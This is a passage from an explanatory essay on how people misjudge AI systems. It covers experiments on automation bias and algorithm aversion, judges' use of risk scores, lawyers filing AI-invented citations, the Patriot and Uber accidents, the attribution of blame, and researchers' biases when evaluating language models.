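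It is less clear whether participants were unreasonable, since they had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three leading models, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models might sensibly have been 76 per cent sure of an answer. The experiments didn't include advice that was usually right, so we can't tell whether participants would have been more confident in such advice.

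The more troubling result is that, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have replaced right answers that some of them knew or could have worked out.

The advice also cost people money. In the third experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payments. Participants without AI got 27 per cent right and declined 41 per cent, which under the payment rule meant a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16 per cent right and declined only 8 per cent, a loss of about 36 cents. The effect did not depend on people asking for help. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and with no money at stake people declined 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without AI.

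The chance to win or lose money made people more cautious in the second experiment. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake. They also got more answers right, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling good advice from bad, because nearly all the advice was wrong and using less of it was bound to help. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 71 per cent of people chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions, but only 51 per cent did for more serious ones. Such caution makes decisions worse when the algorithm is better than the person.

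Film trivia is a narrow test, but Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar evidence from experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

People may also confuse what they can look up with what they know. Fisher and colleagues, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The film experiments measured confidence in an answer, which is slightly different. A person may be confident because they trust the AI, without thinking any better of their own memory.

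### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Qi and Wang report that the experienced open-source programmers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but still believed they had saved time.

This mistake is easy to make because a programmer normally does each job only once, and can't see how long it would have taken with or without AI. METR could make the comparison because it ran a randomised experiment. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to later ones. But it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down in work they know well.

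Qi and Wang's result that workers who overrate an AI may get less done as it improves comes from a simple model. A worker sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it, and then spends time checking and correcting the result. The chance that the project succeeds is:

1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here s is the AI's scale, α is how well that scale translates into success at the task, and t is the time spent checking each project. If setting up a project takes t₀ hours and the worker has C hours in total, the worker has time for C/(t + t₀) projects. More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker can infer s from the model's version or price, but has to guess α.

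Suppose a worker has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. The table shows how many projects succeed if the worker knows α, believes it is a third of its real value, or believes it is three times its real value. In each case the worker chooses the checking time that seems best.

| AI's success rate without checking | Worker judges it accurately | Worker underrates it | Worker overrates it |
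|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| 33% | 39.6 | 38.0 | 33.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent, the worker who overrates it thinks the rate is 45 per cent. This worker cuts checking from 41 minutes per project to 11 and attempts 85 projects instead of 59. But only 32 per cent of them succeed, so the number of successful projects falls below what the worker could have achieved without AI. Qi and Wang call this a scaling paradox. When the AI's success rate reaches 33 per cent, the worker does no checking, but the AI is good enough to bring the number of successful projects back up.

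Underrating the AI does much less harm in this example, because the extra checking still does some good. A firm may even profit when workers slightly underrate the AI, because they check more and so attempt fewer projects, and the firm pays for the AI on each project.

The paradox only appears when workers overrate the AI enough, and Qi and Wang do not measure how much real workers overrate it. In their model, the only loss from a failed project is the time spent on it. In medicine or engineering, where a failure can do lasting harm, cutting the checks would be worse than it looks in the table.

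### Why people may not find out

Experience might correct these beliefs, but most experiments give people little chance to learn from it, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups that received feedback.

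Groups with feedback did slightly better than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = 0.12), while groups without feedback did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people only if they can find out how often the explained answers are right.

This comparison is suggestive at best, because no study in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations. The true average for those 24 could still be below zero. Berger and colleagues found more direct signs of learning in the three studies for which they had trial-by-trial results. Participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time only if they had informative signals to learn from.

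A machine could instead display its confidence in its advice, but people may not notice when that confidence is too high or too low. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 per cent of participants with an overconfident AI recognised the problem, as did 29 per cent of those with an underconfident AI. Most thought the stated confidence was appropriate. People with the overconfident AI adopted its advice more often than people whose AI stated its confidence accurately (70 per cent against 57), and also relied on it wrongly more often (41 per cent against 28).

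Outside experiments, people often don't get the feedback that would correct a mistaken belief about an AI. Qi and Wang describe what De Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias, in which people learn whether the AI was right only when they follow it. If a radiologist orders a biopsy because a program flagged a shadow, the biopsy shows her whether the flag was right. If she dismisses the flag, she may never find out. A doctor who thinks poorly of the program and dismisses most of its flags will therefore see little evidence that could change her mind.

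The opposite mistake can last too. A programmer who believes that AI saves time has no reason to do a job without it, so has nothing to compare against. Even careful records may soon go out of date, because developers often release new models within months.

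## What have these errors done in courts, public offices, war and driving?

In an experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong and can compare people who received it with people who did not. Investigators can rarely make that comparison after an accident. They can often establish what the machine displayed and what the person in charge did, but they usually have to infer that the person trusted the machine too much, and other things have nearly always gone wrong as well. The best evidence from real decisions comes from courts, because some introduced algorithms in ways that let researchers measure the effect.

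### Judges and risk scores

A risk score is a statistical prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date, based on facts such as age and past convictions. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using these scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could ignore the recommendations.

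*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who were alike in most respects but received different recommendations. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff. These offenders were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

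Jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the total for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and they also report no detectable gain in public safety in the published version (2024). Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

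Judges' leniency towards young defendants partly explains this. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. Once judges had the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

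This may not be algorithm aversion, because a judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, because it counted such decisions as mistakes. However, the review *Man and machine* (2026) describes an analysis by Ashesh Rambachan that assumes less about what judges are trying to achieve. He still estimates that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

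Judges also departed from the scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score. Concern for youth can't explain that difference, but the data don't show why judges made these decisions.

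Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool. It could have given only limited help even to a judge who understood it perfectly, because crime is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac built their own score under ideal conditions, and it explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

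### A randomised trial of bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers decided at random whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history. At a first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or accepted a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit. The score led to a recommendation for one or the other.

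| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, though the recommendation was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the recommendation was a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30 per cent of cases, so that figure measures ordinary disagreement rather than overruling. Seeing the recommendation reduced the disagreement to about 25 per cent. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

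The researchers wanted to know whether the recommendations improved decisions, but when someone has to post cash bail, nobody finds out how they would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves much of this problem. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 similar cases with it, and grant signature bonds to 750 people in each group. Without the score, 150 of the 750 miss their court date and 600 turn up. With it, 130 miss their date and 620 turn up, so judges grant 20 fewer signature bonds by mistake. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would turn up on a signature bond, though nobody knows how many. Since 20 more of these people received one in the second group, 20 fewer must have faced cash bail needlessly, so the score prevented 40 mistakes in total.

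In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's rate of mistakes. If the judge had always followed it, he or she would have made more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly by imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it.

This result conflicts with the claim in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that US judges who depart from algorithmic advice typically do so in harmful ways. The trial covers one county and one tool, and its error rate counts an unnecessary cash bail as heavily as a missed crime. Someone who thinks a missed violent crime is much worse might draw a different conclusion from the same cases. But the trial shows that departing from an algorithm's recommendation isn't in itself an error.

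### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Lawyers have made the opposite mistake with language models, which can produce convincing references to court cases that never happened. In the first prominent US example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court ruled in June 2023 on a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such rulings from around the world. It held an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

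The count includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves. It can't show how often people who use AI file invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Stanford CIS examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. They may have had fewer colleagues to check their work, but the sample doesn't test that explanation.

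One of the harshest penalties came in a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist. He said he had found cases through an internet search and then had AI review the brief three times, but he never checked the citations himself. When the court asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and so did a later brief.

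In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the court awarded the lawyer who had reported the fake citations $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The judge wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing". She objected to the losing lawyer's refusal to verify what he filed.

The record establishes that he did not read the cases he cited, but the reason is less certain. A person who gives a case's name, court, volume and page number has usually looked it up, and a lawyer may assume the same of a machine. But Judge Failla found that he acted in bad faith, because he knew the cases might be false or deliberately avoided finding out. That is different from honestly overrating a tool. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a brief still contained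 an AI tool's introduction to "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Whoever filed that brief had probably not read it closely, whatever they believed about AI.

Specialised legal tools still hallucinate, even though they search real legal documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools. A lawyer may trust one because it seems to have looked up the law, but still has to read the cases it cites.

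### Public officials and advice that fits a stereotype

Officials might accept an algorithm's advice when it confirms their prejudices and question it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it and for automation bias in the Netherlands.

In the first experiment, 605 people evaluated teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

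The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment is the most relevant to public offices because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers point out that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently become public. Tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. Awareness of the scandal may have made civil servants more careful, but no experiment from before the scandal is available for comparison. The earlier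 result could also have been specific to its sample. The scandal doesn't show how much of the harm came from individual officials trusting the model too much, since strict laws and harsh enforcement also contributed.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault sometimes showed staff the wrong risk score as they decided which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and could see when the score did not fit. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews research in which police seem to have done worse, following incorrect advice even though nothing required them to. Neither result shows how public officials in general behave.

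### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

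The inquiry found several contributing causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, with too little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

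*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) similarly describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured its automatic settings. The classification error and the training are well documented. The crew's automation bias is an inference, and its strength depends on what else they could have checked. The students in the flight simulation could look at a gauge they knew to be accurate, whereas the Patriot crew had an unanswered signal, a minute to act and an apparent missile coming towards them. Someone who distrusted the system might have fired too. Teaching crews to trust the classification seems a clearer misjudgement than the crew's decision to fire, because the organisation had time to consider how the system could fail.

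### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to rely on it. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, and asked them to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which they saw a partly or fully obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

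Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They did so most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest combined score had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent further up the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. By their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

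The experiment doesn't establish the last part. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers without separating right advice from wrong, so a lower rate could mean that experts caught more errors or that they rejected more good advice. The fall at the highest scores is also uncertain. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31. The 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, but the highest score anyone reached was 0.86, where the curve gives about 19 per cent. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the survey had few experts.

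Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because during practice they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Those who did better during practice changed their answers slightly less often, as they should if they were better at the task.

The participants were members of the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because low-ranking personnel would do this work and have no special reason to judge differently from the public. But *What is Human in Judgment* found that people at West Point and members of the public followed wrong AI advice at different rates, so training and military culture may make a difference.

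### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car maker's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

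The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to counter automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Managers could have reviewed video of the operators but rarely did.

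The operator's phone use is documented, but the role of complacency is more of an inference. Some people look at their phones in ordinary cars, and she might have done the same without automation. But in an ordinary car she would have had to keep steering, and looking away for long would soon have caused trouble. In the automated car, it had no immediate consequence. The board's criticism of Uber holds whether or not automation made her complacent. The company gave one person the monotonous job of watching a mostly reliable system that could not handle a common kind of pedestrian behaviour.

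### Who gets the blame

Prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against Uber when they charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little real control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

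The Tempe case only partly fits her argument. The operator had some control because she could have braked, and the safety board spread its criticism widely, but only the operator was prosecuted.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people divide blame in a similar way. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver drove and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

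When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene, people blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second, on a scale up to 100. Machines also seemed to draw less blame when paired with a human. A machine driver got an average rating of 57 when its backup was a person and 68 when its backup was another machine.

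Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's ability doesn't explain the result. But the machine's rating averaged the ratings for the car and its manufacturer, which may hide differences between the two. The effect also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, though one crash can't confirm it. Neither the system nor the driver braked for a truck, and many reports repeated a rumour that the driver had been watching a film, for which investigators found no evidence. The researchers warn that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly, but jurors also receive evidence and legal instructions that the study's participants did not.

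Courts that punish lawyers for invented citations blame only people, though not always equally. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but penalised only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors.

### How expected blame changes the decision

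People who expect blame may follow or overrule a machine for reasons that have nothing to do with its accuracy. Suppose an official thinks the machine's advice has a probability p of being right. She expects an amount of blame F if she follows it and it is wrong, and an amount O if she overrules it and it was right. Following brings an expected blame of (1 − p) × F, and overruling brings p × O. She therefore protects herself best by following the advice whenever

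p > F / (F + O)

If she would be blamed equally for overruling a correct machine and for following a wrong one, she follows advice that is more likely right than wrong. If overruling a correct machine would bring three times as much blame, she follows any advice with more than a 25 per cent chance of being right, including advice she believes is probably wrong. If following a wrong machine would bring three times as much blame, she needs more than a 75 per cent chance, so she rejects advice she thinks is 70 per cent likely to be right. An observer would see automation bias when she follows advice that is probably wrong and algorithm aversion when she rejects advice that is probably right, although she has judged the machine correctly both times.

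Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would have been harmless. The second mistake usually goes unnoticed because nobody sees what the detained person would have done. A low risk score may protect a lenient judge by serving as a second opinion. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter on average after the state introduced risk scores for them, even though the scores only authorised longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac offer this "political shield" as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

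Accountability can also make people check more carefully. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for elected judges and other officials in the public eye. The effect probably depends on what people must justify. They have a reason to look for the machine's errors if they must justify the accuracy of their decisions, but a reason to follow its advice if they must justify every departure from it.

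The prospect of blame is less likely to keep a vehicle operator watching the road than to influence a judge's decision. A judge who signs an order makes a deliberate choice and can imagine the news coverage. An operator who glances at a phone after many uneventful trips hasn't seen the pedestrian ahead, so she makes no decision about that person. She may know that she would be blamed for a crash and still feel that this glance is safe.

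## Do researchers also measure machines by human standards?

Doctors, judges and drivers rarely test a machine before they use it and depend instead on what researchers and developers report. A researcher who misjudges a system can therefore mislead many users. Researchers know more about AI than most people in the experiments on projection, but they still have to interpret test results. They often borrow their tests and concepts from psychology, which developed them to study people.

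### Human intelligence as one kind among many

Korteling and colleagues argue that human intelligence is a poor yardstick for machines. They use the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence, "the capacity to realize complex goals", which doesn't mention people. A system could meet it with strengths and weaknesses quite unlike ours.

They distinguish a task's difficulty, which is how hard people find it, from its complexity, which is how much computation it takes. Moravec's paradox depends on the same distinction. But they add that psychologists often use the two words interchangeably, and so measure a task's complexity by how well people do it.

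Brains and computers also differ physically. Nerves carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at close to the speed of light. Developers can copy a program to any number of machines, which no one can do with a person's skills. The brain uses less power than a light bulb. Korteling and colleagues conclude that a machine with general intelligence would probably have a very different profile of abilities from ours. By the time it matched us at everything, it would be far ahead at many things, so "human-level AI" may never describe a real system. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) also object that "human-level" assumes a single scale, and propose comparing systems by their profiles.

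This argument shows that a machine's abilities need not resemble ours, but some still might. Human performance is also the right standard for some questions, such as whether a program reads scans better than the radiologists who read them now.

Several statements about the limits of AI in Korteling and colleagues' March 2021 paper are now out of date. They wrote that machines would have trouble interpreting human language in the near future, because it takes a very extensive frame of reference. By 2024, language models matched or exceeded people on many language tasks that had once seemed intractable, according to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language*. Korteling and colleagues also expected most progress to come from many narrow systems, each good at one well-defined task, but a single model can now write code, solve advanced mathematics problems and play unfamiliar games.

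Another of its claims, that AI is unsuited to tasks with little structure or guidance, is only partly out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and aren't as open-ended as the real world.

The paper also overrated machines in some ways. It described AI as fast, accurate and reliable at logic and arithmetic. That is true of calculators, but language models can miscount and invent court cases. These mistakes weaken the main argument only a little, because later systems had a mix of abilities so unfamiliar that even researchers who expected an unfamiliar mix did not foresee it.

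### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish a system's competence, or what it can do, from its performance, or what it does in a particular test. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and nerves may make a student who knows the subject perform badly.

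The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish between a machine that lacks an ability and one that has the ability but is kept from showing it by something about the test. Researchers who study animals already face this problem. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which the test puts similar constraints on people and machines.

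Researchers can compare machines with people unfairly, as a dispute about grammar shows. In the sentence "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man", "doors" and "holds" come in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled complicated sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had faced.

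The examples might have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing an ability they already had. But the same is true of the training that people received, so the original comparison could not show that people were better at grammar.

### Three ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf observe that AI researchers readily ask whether a model's success is misleading, but seldom ask this about a failure. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the resulting error of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence and overlooking incidental obstacles that could have caused it.

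One such obstacle is a question that demands more than the skill being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models were sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". When they asked a model which sentence was better, it had to interpret the question, compare the sentences' grammar and give its answer as a number. They also directly compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on this direct measure, so some were sensitive to the grammar but bad at answering questions about it.

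A model can also fail a test because it is given too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few steps the model chose "jars", but after more steps it chose "glow sticks", the correct answer. A researcher who had stopped it early would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

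The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a language model can add if its procedure works for any numbers, however strange the procedure looks. We can fairly say that a model can't add if it has only memorised a long list of sums, because it will fail on new ones. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra played the puzzle games with the help of a compact notation it had made up, such as "retract10 to2" for one move in a plan. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that Astra had not understood the game because a person would have pictured the board.

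The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related mistake he calls anthropofabulation, which is defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people perform it. For example, a language model's explanation of its answer may not accurately describe how it reached that answer. Concluding that the model therefore can't be reasoning would be anthropofabulation, because it assumes that reasoners know how they reach their answers, and people often don't. Korteling and colleagues write that we can learn nothing from our conscious thoughts about how they arose, and ask whether a real black box might deserve more trust than one that makes up explanations.

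Some researchers would say that human ability is still the natural standard for language models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point. They argue that researchers can use human memory or reasoning to decide what to look for in a model, as long as they don't require the model to have the human version.

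### The charge that researchers overrate models

Altmeyer and colleagues make the opposite complaint in their 2024 position paper, arguing that researchers see signs of human-like understanding in patterns that have simpler explanations. They say commercial pressure and competition to publish make this worse.

Their main example is a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which spread widely online as evidence that language models learn maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark fed place names to a model and recorded its internal activity. They then used a linear probe, a simple statistical formula, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity, with some success.

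Altmeyer and colleagues repeated the exercise with a small, untrained neural network. They gave it noisy coordinates mixed with other information, and a probe could still recover a rough map from its activity. The network can't have understood geography, so a successful probe doesn't prove understanding. However, this network was given the coordinates, while the language model was given only names. To get from "Paris" to a position on a map, the language model must have learned something in training, even if only an association.

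A second experiment used a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank. Altmeyer and colleagues found that a probe could predict inflation from the model's activity about as well as a simple forecasting formula. They then gave the model sentences about birds, including one about returning the number of doves to target to avoid "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation when the sentences described bird numbers rising and lower when they described them falling.

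This is good evidence that the probe picked up something more general than prices, perhaps the language of rising and falling. The effect was somewhat weaker for birds than for prices, so the model did not treat the two subjects exactly alike. The model was also much smaller than those in the map study, and the experiment can't show what those models understand.

The choice of scoring rule can also make progress look more dramatic than it is. Altmeyer and colleagues cite Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that new abilities may seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers score them. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 60 to 90 per cent, its share of fully correct five-digit answers rises from 8 to 59 per cent. Steady improvement on individual digits will therefore look like a leap to a researcher who counts only fully correct answers.

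The same researcher can have both biases. Millière and Rathkopf warn against correcting one with the other, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

### What evidence would settle a dispute

Appealing to a model's hidden competence can become an excuse, because defenders can always blame a failure on some obstacle. That explanation is useful only if it predicts that the model will succeed once the obstacle is gone. A claim that a model understands something also needs a test it could fail. Altmeyer and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever claims human-like intelligence, and ask researchers to consider how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.

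| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An incidental obstacle caused the failure | The model succeeds when researchers remove the obstacle without giving away the answer | It still fails |
| An unfamiliar method is a real skill | The method works on new kinds of problem | It works only on problems like those in training |
| The model uses a concept that a probe has found | Altering that internal pattern changes the model's answers as expected | The answers stay the same, or unrelated sentences set off the same pattern |
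| People are better at the task | People still do better with equal instructions, practice and aids | The gap closes under equal conditions |

Researchers may disagree about what counts as an obstacle. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly without a tool such as a counting program.

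Giving the model such a tool would test this reply. If the model then solved the shuffled problems, counting would have been the obstacle. A critic could still say that keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy, since people have to do it too, although they can look back at the printed alphabet. The researchers would then agree about what the model can do but disagree about whether to call it reasoning by analogy, and another experiment wouldn't settle that.

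### One model and three scores

The latest results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a conclusion can depend on such choices. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that typically take a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and sometimes days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). On Tier 4, the hardest part, Astra solved all but one of the problems, a score of 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum.

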